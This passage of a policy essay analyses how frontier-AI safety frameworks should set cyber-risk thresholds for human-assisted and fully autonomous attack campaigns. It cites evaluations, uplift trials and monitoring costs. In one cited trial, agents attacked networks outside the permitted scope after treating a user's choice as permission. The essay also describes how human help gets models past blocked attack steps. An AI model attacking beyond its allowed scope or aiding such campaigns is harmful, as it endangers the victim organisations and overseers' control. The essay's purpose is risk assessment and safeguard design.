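| One operator, one month | 320 | $3.1 million | $313 million |
| One operator, one year | 4,000 | $250,000 | $25 million |
| Ten operators, one year | 40,000 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |

One person could therefore cause $1 billion of damage in a year at an average of $250,000 per target. If only five in 30 attacks succeeded, each successful one would have to cause $1.5 million of damage. That much seems possible for attacks that shut down a business, but not for break-ins at websites with little worth stealing. It looks unrealistic for one operator to cause $100 billion of damage unless the targets include critical systems.

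The shortage of operators hardly matters for attacks on critical systems. An attack on a single power grid or payment network might do more damage than thousands of thefts, and at B's rate it would take half an hour of approvals. Even if it took a hundred times as long, one person could handle it in little more than a working week.

The objection is strongest when the harm is spread across many targets. At $10,000 per target, an attacker would need 100,000 targets to cause $1 billion of damage. In B, this would take 25 operators a year, while in C, about 114 agents could do it in the same time. A government or a large criminal group could probably find 25 people, but someone working alone could not, so full autonomy would remove a limit on the damage that person could do.

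The operator can also raise the limit, while keeping some control, by approving targets in batches. If each approval covered ten similar targets, the human time would fall to three minutes per target, and one person could handle 160 targets a day, or 40,000 a year. A rule based only on whether a human approved the steps would treat this campaign the same as the original case B, although it could reach ten times as many victims.

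## How to test a model working with a human operator

Case B works only if the agents can handle the steps between checkpoints, and a developer has to test whether they can. Most published tests give the model no human help, so a model that gets stuck once near the end fails, even though a person might have got it moving again within minutes.

### Twenty steps and a few repairs

Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the model has a 95% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attack. If the model works alone, its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

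Now let a person repair failed steps. The probability of exactly k failures is

C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k steps fail. This comes to 35.8% for no failures, 37.7% for one, 18.9% for two and 6.0% for three. If the person may repair up to two failed steps, the attack succeeds 92% of the time. With up to three repairs, it succeeds 98% of the time. The person has little to do, because on average only one step in 20 fails.

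The calculation assumes that the operator notices every failure and that every repair works. If only half the repairs work, two repairs raise the success rate to 59% and three raise it to 60%, so allowing more repairs hardly helps an operator who can't fix things reliably.

It also assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster on difficult targets. Suppose the failure rate per step is 1% on half the targets and 9% on the other half, which averages 5%. The model alone would then finish 48% of the time, and two repairs would raise this to 87%. The human still makes a large difference, but a smaller one than if failures were independent.

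Some failures are beyond repair. If the model sets off an alarm and the defenders shut it out, the operator can't undo that.

### Testing the model alone

Building a realistic network for a test without humans takes skilled work, but testers can then reuse it for every new model and pay only for computing power.

AISI runs such tests on simulated networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step break-in at a simulated company in two of ten attempts. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done so before. No model had yet completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system.

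A 20% success rate over 32 steps implies that the model completes each step about 95% of the time, if the steps are independent and equally hard. On those assumptions, allowing two repairs would raise the rate to 79%, and allowing three would raise it to 93%. Ten attempts are far too few for a forecast, and real steps vary in difficulty, but a model that fails eight times out of ten on its own could already be good enough for B.

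Testers can learn more by looking at each stage of an attack separately. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did this for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that required the skills needed at those stages.

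The model solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and about 6% at exploiting flaws. An attacker who was good at exploiting flaws but bad at hiding might have gained more from this model than you'd expect from its overall score. The scores are out of date, but the method is still suitable for testing assisted use because it shows which stages a person would have to handle. Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed measuring how much AI reduces the time and expertise that a stage requires, a measure that doesn't depend on the model finishing alone.

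Testing each stage of an attack separately doesn't measure whether a model can link the stages. A model may steal a login in one exercise and use a login it was given in another, yet fail to steal a login and then use it in a real network.

Test results also depend on the tools the model is given. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that its models couldn't break into simulated networks of about 50 computers on their own, but succeeded with simple instructions when researchers gave them a set of tools built for such attacks. A skilled person had still contributed, by building the tools before the attack began. Testers who provide only basic tools can underestimate what a model could do even in case C.

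### A fixed budget of human help

Testers can also let a person intervene a limited number of times. To match case B, they would allow five six-minute interventions. They would run the same tasks without help, with approvals only, and with hints and repairs, then compare the success rates.

If a model succeeds in the approvals-only runs, where the person only ever answers "yes", it can probably manage case C too, and the operator is there out of caution. A model that succeeds only with hints is the weaker kind that a full-autonomy threshold misses.

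The person giving the hints should not have seen the solution. Someone who built the test network knows which flaw gives access, and could reveal more in one sentence than a real attacker could work out in a day. A fairer test would use an outsider whose skills match those of the attackers the developer is worried about.

This design takes fairly little of the operator's time. Ten networks with five attempts each would require at most 25 hours of the operator's attention for each kind of help, although the agents would run much longer. The main weakness is that one talented or careless operator could change the result, so testers need several operators. The design also doesn't show what the operators could have done without the model.

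An early comparison found a large benefit from human help. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) introduced 33 hacking tasks and used them to test a fully autonomous agent and one that a person could assist. The autonomous agent solved 21% of the tasks, and the assisted agent solved 64%. On the 11 tasks based on real software flaws, the autonomous agent solved one and the assisted agent solved eight.

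These results are from 2024 models, and today's models would do much better alone. The two agents also differed in design, so the person's help may not account for all of the improvement. A success rate alone doesn't show how much help the agent received, so a fixed budget for that help is useful.

Gioacchini and colleagues also divided each task into milestones, such as finding the target machine or getting into it. Milestones are worth copying because they show how many steps a failed agent had left.

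### Trials with and without the model

The best way to measure uplift is a controlled trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. To learn what the human adds, testers also need to run the model alone on the same task, preferably many times.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, made all three comparisons. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration testing experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and internal zones behind it. The researchers gave each confirmed finding between one and eight points for severity. They also ran the same AI system once without a person.

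| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average severity score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |

How dangerous the model looks depends on the measure used. The model alone did better on severity score than the average person using it, but it failed to get into the internal network, while most of the people using it succeeded. Internal access matters more for a theft like the one in case B, since a company's most valuable files are rarely on internet-facing machines.

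Having the model raised the share of people who reached the internal network by 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 24 to 76 points, so the benefit was clearly large but its exact size is uncertain. The comparison between the teams and the model alone is much weaker, because a single failed run could be bad luck. A model that could get inside 65% of the time, as the teams did, would still fail 35% of the time.

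The records of what participants did strengthen the evidence that the human contribution mattered. Of the 13 people with the model who got inside, 12 entered through the same web application. The model running alone kept working on a different application and never got further. One participant's model also stalled on that different application, but it got inside after the participant told it to go back to the useful one, an instruction that takes a few seconds to give.

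Another participant needed even less expertise. When the model concluded that it had run out of ways to get further, the participant told it to continue and later to search more broadly, and the model broke in. A third participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. Testers could add an automatic "keep looking" message to their model-alone tests, which might close part of the gap without a human.

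Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by participants, an average of 57 per person, whereas the operator in B intervened five times per target. Nearly a fifth of the participants' interventions came while they were organising and reporting results, and a thief could skip much of that work. In 65% of cases, the model continued the same line of attack afterwards. The trial therefore shows that people can help a model a great deal, but not whether half an hour of attention would have been enough.

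Trials like this are slow and need many people. The fees came to only about $6,000, but the participants spent 320 hours testing, and experts then had to review 550 claimed findings. A developer could hardly repeat this for every version of a model before release.

Data on human teams are scarce. Yu and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic study of how language models change human penetration testing. The study covers one network and one model, and doesn't show how an expert would perform with a model as capable as Astra.

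Their survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience suggests that models usually work with human help. Of the 159 who used language models for this work, 87% said some human intervention was still necessary, most often at key decision points. Of the 60 who usually gave the model a whole goal, 46 still had to intervene. Nearly all the responses came from mainland China, and professionals may be more careful than criminals, but the results are still a reason not to rely on tests of the model alone.

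### Recording the operator's skill and time

Testers should record an operator's hacking skill and skill with AI separately. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of an in-person hacking contest, found that people with little hacking skill but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while people with intermediate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges. A tester who recorded only "intermediate hacker" could badly underestimate what someone at that level can do after a few months of practice with agents.

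Biologists have faced similar problems in laboratory trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly and recording each person's background in as much detail as ethics rules allow. Observers also need clear rules about when to step in, because a helpful remark can spoil the result. According to the study, a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit, and the aim should be to understand how different people work with AI. In cyber tests, this probably means reporting results for novices and experts separately instead of averaging them.

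Testers can use screen recordings to measure how many minutes the operator spends reading, thinking and typing. They should record time spent waiting for the agents separately. If the operator handles several targets at once, testers should also measure how long the operator takes to remember what was happening on each.

Each intervention also needs a label. Yu and colleagues used six: approving an action, steering the next step, checking something, correcting an error, giving information, and restricting what the model does. Two experts labelled the interventions independently and mostly agreed. Steering made up 48% of the interventions and approvals only 17%, so a test that allowed only approvals would have left out most of what the operators contributed.

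Testers should also use technical controls to block agents from networks outside the test, since having a person present is not enough to keep them out. Of the 20 participants who worked with the model, 15 had at least one action outside the permitted networks, compared with two of the 20 who worked without it. One participant picked an option the model had proposed, and the model treated that choice as permission to attack a forbidden network.

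### How OpenAI classified Astra

In early August 2026, after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It reached a firm conclusion on 1 September, after more testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most important tests. Experts asked Astra, which could use up to 64 subagents, to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI let the experts supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

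OpenAI acknowledged that a researcher normally directs the agent, suggests ideas, points it to a familiar part of the software and stops it from following dead ends. The tests excluded all of this because OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do alone. That was right for a threshold with an autonomy condition, but it left out the kind of help an operator in B might give.

The browser test included one human contribution. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack, but the experts found that it worked only on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. A strict reader could call that request an intervention, because Astra had stopped at the wrong version. OpenAI reports no such request in the operating-system test, where Astra built a working exploit within 12 hours.

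The security lab Irregular, an outside tester, found clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest group. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw the model break into targets they considered hardened. The two groups may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different amounts of time.

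A test with a human partner couldn't have changed Astra's classification, but it matters for models just below the threshold. In one internal exercise with 22 software targets, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. We can't tell from this exercise how many of the 21 targets Sol didn't break into alone an expert could have broken into with its help.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview had more mixed results. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card, it could carry out complete attacks on small company networks with weak security. It also completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert more than ten hours. But it could not complete a simulated attack on the computers that run industrial equipment, and it found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

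These failures would be a good reason to keep a model below a tier that requires it to defeat hardened targets alone, though they don't establish that Anthropic made a tier decision on that basis. They also wouldn't show that the model was safe with a skilled operator, who might have been able to supply the exploit the model couldn't find and leave it to do the rest.

### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

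In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to use several tests and sources of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, since one result will rarely settle the question. It added that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The methods it lists include controlled trials, hacking challenges, simulated networks and probing by experts.

The Forum also recommends testing for bottlenecks by checking whether a model does much better than other available resources at certain difficult tasks. It counts both assistance and autonomous work for finding new exploits, writing complex malware and gaining further access inside a system, but only autonomous work for a complete attack on a hardened target. A developer who followed this list would notice if a model was very useful at single stages, but might never test whether a person and the model could complete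 an attack together.

The Forum found that company thresholds mostly concern either novices who get help from a model or models that attack by themselves. The frameworks generally don't discuss what highly skilled attackers could do with these tools, though the Forum warns that such attackers may be able to cause the most harm. A developer could get reassuring results from both a trial with novices and a test of the model alone without learning what an expert who directs 30 agents could do.

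### Do generous tests already cover assisted use?

A developer might object that tests with human operators are unnecessary because its testers already give the model good tools, plenty of time and many attempts, and it treats a model as over the threshold whenever it can't rule that out. On this view, a model good enough for B should get the stricter safeguards anyway.

Repeated attempts can make up for random failures. The model in the 20-step example finishes only 36% of the time, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On Irregular's multi-stage attacks, Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. The "cannot rule out" rule also worked well for Astra, because OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was sure.

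But more attempts don't help with a step the model can never do. Suppose it always fails one of the 20 steps and completes each of the others 95% of the time. On its own, it never finishes. If a person does the step it always fails and can repair two others, the attack succeeds 93% of the time. The "cannot rule out" rule doesn't help either, because testers can rule out the model succeeding alone.

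We don't know how often real models have such a gap in their abilities. The model that failed to reach the internal network in the trial by Yu and colleagues may have had one, or may have been unlucky. Another 19 runs would have helped to settle this, and would probably have cost a few hundred dollars at most, given how little the participants' use of the model cost.

Developers who prefer to rely on generous tests can at least check where the failed attempts ended. If the attempts ended at different steps, more attempts or a slightly better model will probably succeed. If they all ended at the same step, testers should have a person do that step and let the model continue. This takes a few hours of an expert's time and could reveal that a model that fails on its own would be very useful to an attacker willing to help it.

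## How to write thresholds for partial automation or uplift

Developers need a threshold for models that can't finish an attack alone but are very useful to an attacker who helps them. Such a threshold has to either limit the amount of human help or ignore the help and measure what attackers gain from the model. Deleting the words about humans from a full-autonomy threshold is simpler, but it could make the threshold too broad. OpenAI's goal clause, for example, would then cover any model that can "devise and execute" novel attacks on hardened targets, however much help it gets. That could include a model that needs 30 hours of an expert's time for a 40-hour attack, and many ordinary coding agents might qualify.

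### Six sample wordings

The table applies six wordings to the three cases, on the assumption that a skilled hacker without AI needs 40 hours per company and costs $100 an hour, and that the advice in case A reduces the time to 30 hours.

| What it measures | Sample sentence | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | "The model can do at least 90% of the work of an end-to-end attack." | Outside | Depends on what counts as work | Covered |
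| Checkpoints | "The model can carry out an end-to-end attack with at most five checkpoints per target." | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Operator time | "The model can carry out an end-to-end attack with at most one hour of operator time per target." | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Cost | "The model cuts the cost of an end-to-end attack by at least 90%." | Outside | Covered if the AI costs at most $350 per target | Covered if the AI costs at most $400 per target |
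| Victims | "The model lets one person break into at least ten times as many organisations per month." | Outside | Covered if enough attacks succeed | Covered if enough attacks succeed |
| Expected harm | "The model adds at least $1 billion a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks." | Depends on a forecast | Depends on a forecast | Depends on a forecast |

The first three are partial-automation thresholds and the others are uplift thresholds.

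### How partial-automation wordings fail

The AI's share of the work in B could be anywhere from 72% to 99.5%, depending on whether one counts hours, actions or preparation. A drafter can fix this by specifying the share "of the hours a skilled attacker would need without AI", which makes the share another way of stating the labour saving. An AI share of 90% leaves a person a tenth of the original work, a tenfold saving, and 99% is a hundredfold saving. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the AI's share but halves the human work.

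Testers can change the number of checkpoints without changing the model. If a model needs ten hints per target, they can combine the hints into five longer reviews, and the model meets the limit of five. If they set the agents to ask permission before each of 1,000 actions, the model far exceeds the limit, even if the operator approves everything without looking. A threshold could require testers to use the fewest checkpoints at which the attack still works, but each checkpoint could last for hours.

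Operator time is the best of the three measures because merging approvals doesn't affect it. It still needs a minimum difficulty. If a skilled person can break into a badly defended website by hand in 45 minutes, even the adviser in A meets a one-hour limit there. The measure also counts a novice's minute the same as an expert's, and it can miss a very large attack on a single target. For example, if AI cut an attack on a power grid from 4,000 hours of a skilled team's work to 20 hours of operator time, the attack would take 200 times less human time but still be far over the one-hour limit.

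The problem with low cut-offs is that they cover ordinary coding agents. In August 2026, OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, or about 76% of the total running time. They were doing research, not hacking, but the same kind of agent would probably do more than half of the work in a penetration test, so a 50% threshold would cover almost any good coding agent. Raising the percentage helps, but requiring a complete attack on a defended organisation helps more, since many useful coding agents can't carry one out.

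### How uplift wordings fail

Whether a model crosses a threshold worded in terms of cost depends on prices as well as abilities. In B, the operator's half hour costs $50, so the AI can cost up to $350 per target before the total exceeds a tenth of the original $4,000. If the developer charges $500 per target at launch, the model would not cross the threshold, but it would if a year later the price fell to $300. By then the developer would already have released it with weaker safeguards.

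Counting victims gives too much weight to easy targets, since someone who breaks into a hundred online shops may do less damage than someone who breaks into one bank. The result also depends on how often the attacks succeed. With 160 working hours a month, a hacker without AI can attack four companies and the operator in B can attack 320. If every attack succeeds, the number of victims rises 80-fold. If the hacker always succeeds but the agents succeed one time in ten, it rises only eightfold, and B falls outside the threshold.

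The expected-harm wording leaves the most to judgement. An estimate multiplies at least the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker, the success rate and the damage per successful attack. If each of these could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Two honest teams could therefore classify the same model differently, and they might never learn which classification was right.

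All three uplift wordings need a baseline to compare the model with. A moving baseline, such as "compared with other available models", lets the danger grow in small steps. If each new model raises an attacker's output by 30% over the last, nine successive models raise it more than tenfold, even though no single model comes near that increase.

A fixed baseline prevents this. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. That order seems right, since a model's rating then doesn't fall just because a competitor has released something dangerous. But a fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year, as fewer skilled hackers work without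 AI.

### Thresholds for AI research

Companies have already written thresholds for partial automation in AI research, where they worry that AI could advance its own development faster than anyone can make it safe.

Google DeepMind recommends different protection against theft for the two levels mentioned earlier. For "acceleration", where a model has already sped up AI progress substantially, it recommends level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For "automation", where a model can do the work of any of Google DeepMind's AI research teams at comparable cost, it recommends level 4. It reasons that a thief who stole a model at the automation level, and had enough computing power, could quickly build something much more powerful. At the acceleration level, it expects much of the benefit to come from the systems and workflows around the model, which the thief wouldn't have.

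OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires much less than automation. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research, which OpenAI defines in two ways. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman AI research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months.

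The duties differ just as much. The only specific safeguard at High is security controls, while at Critical OpenAI has to halt development, as it also must for cyber. A company can accept an easily met threshold when crossing it triggers few duties.

In March 2025, Anthropic similarly distinguished between fully automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating AI progress. A later version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI improves twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI improving twice as fast. The two conditions are quite different because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress.

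Anthropic has found the threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, models scored too well on its best tests based on research tasks for those tests to be informative, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

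In a November filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both can be true, because a company can speed up without any one model being responsible. But a drafter who wants to decide which model needs safeguards should avoid wording that a company can meet when none of its models does.

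### What a cyber pair would look like

A cyber version of Google DeepMind's pair might read as follows:

- Acceleration: "People have used the model to carry out cyberattacks substantially faster than at historical rates."
- Automation: "The model can fully automate the work of any team of professional hackers, at comparable cost."

C would meet the automation level if the agents were as good as the best teams. B would probably meet the acceleration level, but only after someone had carried out the campaign, because the wording is "have used" rather than "could use". This delay matters less for AI research, where the company is the user and can watch its own progress. Google DeepMind says it can rely on such internal information because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. In cybercrime, however, attackers may try harder than the company's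 testers, and the company sees only part of what they do, so the cyber version has to use "could".

OpenAI's assistant standard is also easy to restate: "The model's effect equals giving every competent attacker a skilled full-time assistant." An assistant as skilled as the attacker would roughly double the attacker's output. B is far above that, with an 80-fold labour saving, and A is below it, because cutting 40 hours to 30 raises output by only a third.

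The problem with an assistant standard is that many other models would also meet it. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with a cheap Chinese model made 2.7 times as many confirmed findings as people without one. Findings aren't complete attacks, but the result suggests that fairly ordinary models would qualify. The standard could trigger light duties, such as better protection against theft, but it would be far too low for restricting who may use a model.

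OpenAI's lagging indicator is worth adopting for a different purpose, as a trigger for reclassifying models. A confirmed campaign that meets a threshold is strong evidence that the model used in it can meet that threshold, regardless of its test results. A framework could require the developer to reclassify the model within a few days of learning about such a campaign.

### METR's example tiers

METR's November 2025 revision of its example framework kept the cyber tier described earlier, with its eight-hour test, and added a higher tier for autonomous campaigns that last several days and need expert planning. The test for the higher tier is 50% success at 40-hour challenges.

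A model good enough for B would easily pass the eight-hour test, which requires only a 50% success rate. To complete all six stretches of the earlier 48-hour attack half of the time, without repeating any, it would have to complete each stretch about 89% of the time. The test is also cheap because it needs no operator, but like other tests of separate stages, it doesn't show whether the model can link the stages.

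METR's condition that the attacks cost no more than human experts is less strict than it sounds. A model that succeeds 50% of the time needs two attempts on average for each success. If an expert's eight hours cost $800, the model meets the condition as long as each attempt costs no more than $400.

METR also kept its note about uplift tiers. It now says that one risk may need several tiers, such as one for help to novices and another for help to experts. It also says that tiers should be defined by capabilities, which counts against the wordings based on victims and expected harm, because both depend on how attackers and victims behave as well as on what the model can do.

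The safeguards in the example are useful even to someone who rejects its definitions. At the lower tier, the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber abilities, and may send other users' requests to a weaker model. At the higher tier, the developer also sets usage limits that prevent "sustained campaign-style operations". Those limits would hinder the operator in B as much as the attacker in C, but under METR's wording the model in B might never reach the tier that requires them.

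METR's example threshold for AI research, in the August 2025 version, can be met without full autonomy. A model meets it by either completing eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time or making researchers more than twice as fast. The second condition covers a model that works poorly alone but very well with a person, though METR didn't include a similar alternative for cyber.

### The dispute over autonomy and uplift

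Critics of thresholds that require autonomy argue that AI may greatly increase what people can do before it automates anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, raises this objection even to OpenAI's High level for cyber, because the definition uses the word "automating". The commentary finds it scary that AI might "massively boost humans" before that point.

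METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes much the same criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had argued that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. According to the review, that argument did not account for the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it.

But the same review shows why uplift is hard to use. Some of the evidence came from surveys about how much the model helped, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Uplift for cyberattacks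 would be even harder to measure, because a company can't survey the criminals who use its model the way it surveys its own researchers.

The case for an early threshold for cyber misuse is stronger when people can download a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw the model after that. Several of the 2026 campaigns used software or models that anyone could run. The commentary on OpenAI's framework suggests that the stakes are fairly low for models that a developer runs on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. That is one reason to doubt that these models need an early threshold. Anthropic did notice GTG-1002, though only after several break-ins.

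Another doubt is whether cyberattacks alone are catastrophic enough to need a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands that argument but finds it odd that Anthropic's August report left cyber out of its core threat models. He thinks the company needs to deal with cyber risk in practice. The argument is a better guide to which safeguards to choose than to whether to measure the risk, because a developer without a cyber threshold may not notice when attacks become severe.

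A threshold based on operator time covers models that still need some human help. Testers can measure operator time with a stopwatch, without forecasting total harm or running a survey. They do need to estimate how long the attack would take without AI, but only once for each test network, because they can reuse the estimate for every later model.

### A draft with two limbs

The following draft joins a full-autonomy limb and an operator-time limb:

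> A model meets this threshold if, with suitable tools, it can succeed in at least one in ten end-to-end attacks on organisations with ordinary defences, where either (a) the attack would take a skilled person at least eight hours without generative AI, and nobody takes part after launch; or (b) it would take a skilled person at least 40 hours without generative AI, and people spend no more than one hour on each organisation.

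The threshold should also define human time. Reading, deciding, typing, correcting, checking results and planning for a particular organisation all count. Choosing the target and the goal doesn't count, and neither does waiting for the agents. If someone works on several organisations at once, testers divide the time among them. Building tools that work against any organisation doesn't count, but testers should record how long it took.

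A meets neither limb, because the person spends 30 hours on the attack. C meets the autonomy limb. B meets the operator-time limb because the operator spends half an hour per company, even if the model is too weak to manage alone. The operator-time limb also covers an operator who approves ten companies at a time, and one who spends the 15 hours writing 30 detailed plans before launch and then does nothing.

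The two limbs need different difficulty levels. If both required a 40-hour attack, the autonomy limb would be redundant, because a model that needs no human time also needs less than an hour. The autonomy limb covers easier attacks because, without an operator, only computing power limits how often an attacker can repeat them. An eight-hour attack is less worrying if it needs an operator, because an hour of human time per target would cut the labour only eightfold.

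The draft doesn't cover the power-grid example. A drafter who worries about such targets could allow "one hour, or one-fortieth of the time a skilled person would need, whichever is longer". For a 4,000-hour attack, that allows 100 hours of operator time. But this rule is more complicated, and testers could hardly check it directly, since nobody will build and run 4,000-hour tests.

Like any threshold that covers B, the draft also covers models that honest penetration testers use, so the safeguards have to distinguish good users from bad ones.

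### How to choose the numbers

The hour of operator time should come from the harm a drafter wants to prevent:

time limit per organisation = operator hours per year × success rate × damage per success / yearly harm

Suppose five operators each work 2,000 hours a year, succeed in one attempt out of ten, and do $1 million of damage per success. To prevent $1 billion of harm a year, the limit on human work per attempt is 10,000 hours × 0.1 × $1 million / $1 billion, or one hour.

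The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. With a single operator, it falls to 12 minutes, and B is no longer covered. It also falls to 12 minutes if each success does only $200,000 of damage. If each success does $5 million of damage, one operator is enough to justify the full hour. People may still disagree about these assumptions, but they can use the formula to see which one they disagree about.

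| Choice | In the draft | Evidence that would help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator time | One hour | Losses per break-in; number of people in attacking groups | Too short misses B; too long catches weak assistants |
| Difficulty, autonomy limb | Eight hours | Timed attacks by skilled people without AI | Too low catches simple scanning tools |
| Difficulty, operator-time limb | 40 hours | The same timed attacks; the smallest labour saving that matters | Too low catches ordinary coding agents |
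| Success rate | One in ten | Results of real campaigns | Too high misses attackers who can afford to fail |
| Operator's skill | A professional penetration tester | Skills of the people behind past attacks | A novice may fail where a real attacker would succeed |

Thresholds should set the required success rate below METR's 50%. GTG-1002 broke into "a handful" of about 30 targets. If that means five, it succeeded about 17% of the time, and a 50% requirement would have excluded one of the most serious campaigns on record.

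Ruling out a lower success rate takes more testing. Five failures in a row are enough to rule out a true success rate of 50% with about 95% confidence, but testers need 29 to rule out 10%. Those figures assume independent attempts, so 29 runs on the same network would be weaker evidence than 29 on different ones.

Fixed numbers also become outdated. Once every new model passes the eight-hour test, the test no longer separates dangerous models from less dangerous ones, as happened with Anthropic's research tests. METR's example framework handles this by always including at least one tier beyond what current models can do. A drafter can do the same and set a date for reviewing the hours. The baseline of "without generative AI" should stay fixed when the numbers change.

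### What the operator-time limb adds in cost and false alarms

The extra testing is fairly cheap. Testers can first run the model without a human operator and stop there if it meets the autonomy limb. Otherwise, 29 attempts take at most 29 hours of an operator's time. Three operators with different backgrounds would need up to 87 hours in total, or $8,700 at $100 an hour. Building realistic networks costs much more, but a developer needs many of them to test the autonomy limb anyway.

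The larger burden comes from having to safeguard more models. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack, a model working alone must complete each step about 89% of the time to succeed in one attempt out of ten. If a person can repair two failures, 76% is enough. The operator-time limb therefore adds the models between 76% and 89% for an attack of that kind. If models improve quickly, a developer may pass through that range in a single release, and the limb would then require safeguards only one model earlier. Safeguarding that model still matters if attackers could keep using it for years.

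Monitoring is probably the most expensive safeguard to run. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds a fifth to computing costs. If monitoring customers added the same share, a developer that spends $100 million a year running a newly covered model would spend another $20 million a year to monitor all its use. Monitoring only the sessions that involve hacking would be much cheaper.

False alarms add to this, because attacks are rare compared with honest security work. Suppose customers start a million security-related sessions a month and 100 of them are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to show that the most serious kind of internal alert is a false positive, or they are expected to pause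 the activity. If each customer alarm took 30 minutes to check, the developer would need more than 30 full-time reviewers. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest sessions, the developer would need about three or four.

Identity checks can reduce the burden further. Reviewers have much less to investigate when a security company has proved its identity and its clients have agreed to the tests. But the checks are hardest on students and independent researchers, who may have trouble proving a legitimate purpose.

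How much the limb helps depends on the rest of the framework. OpenAI's High level probably already covers a model good enough for B, so adding the limb there would mostly settle an argument about wording. It would help most at a company that had copied METR's cyber tier and applied the word "autonomously" strictly.

The draft joins its conditions with "or", so a model that needs an hour of human help per target gets the same safeguards as one that needs none. This is reasonable for identity checks, monitoring and usage limits, which would hinder attacks with or without human help. But the same treatment is hard to justify for a halt in development, which is partly meant to address the danger that a model will act without anyone's approval.

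## Whether graded autonomy levels would close the gap

A graded autonomy framework has several levels, from human-run to AI-run, each with different duties. Unlike the two-limb draft, it could require a halt in development only for models that need no human help.

Researchers have proposed several such scales, mostly for organisations that want to use agents safely. They didn't design the scales with thieves in mind, and cases A, B and C don't always fall at the levels a drafter would want.

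### Grading the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by what its user does:

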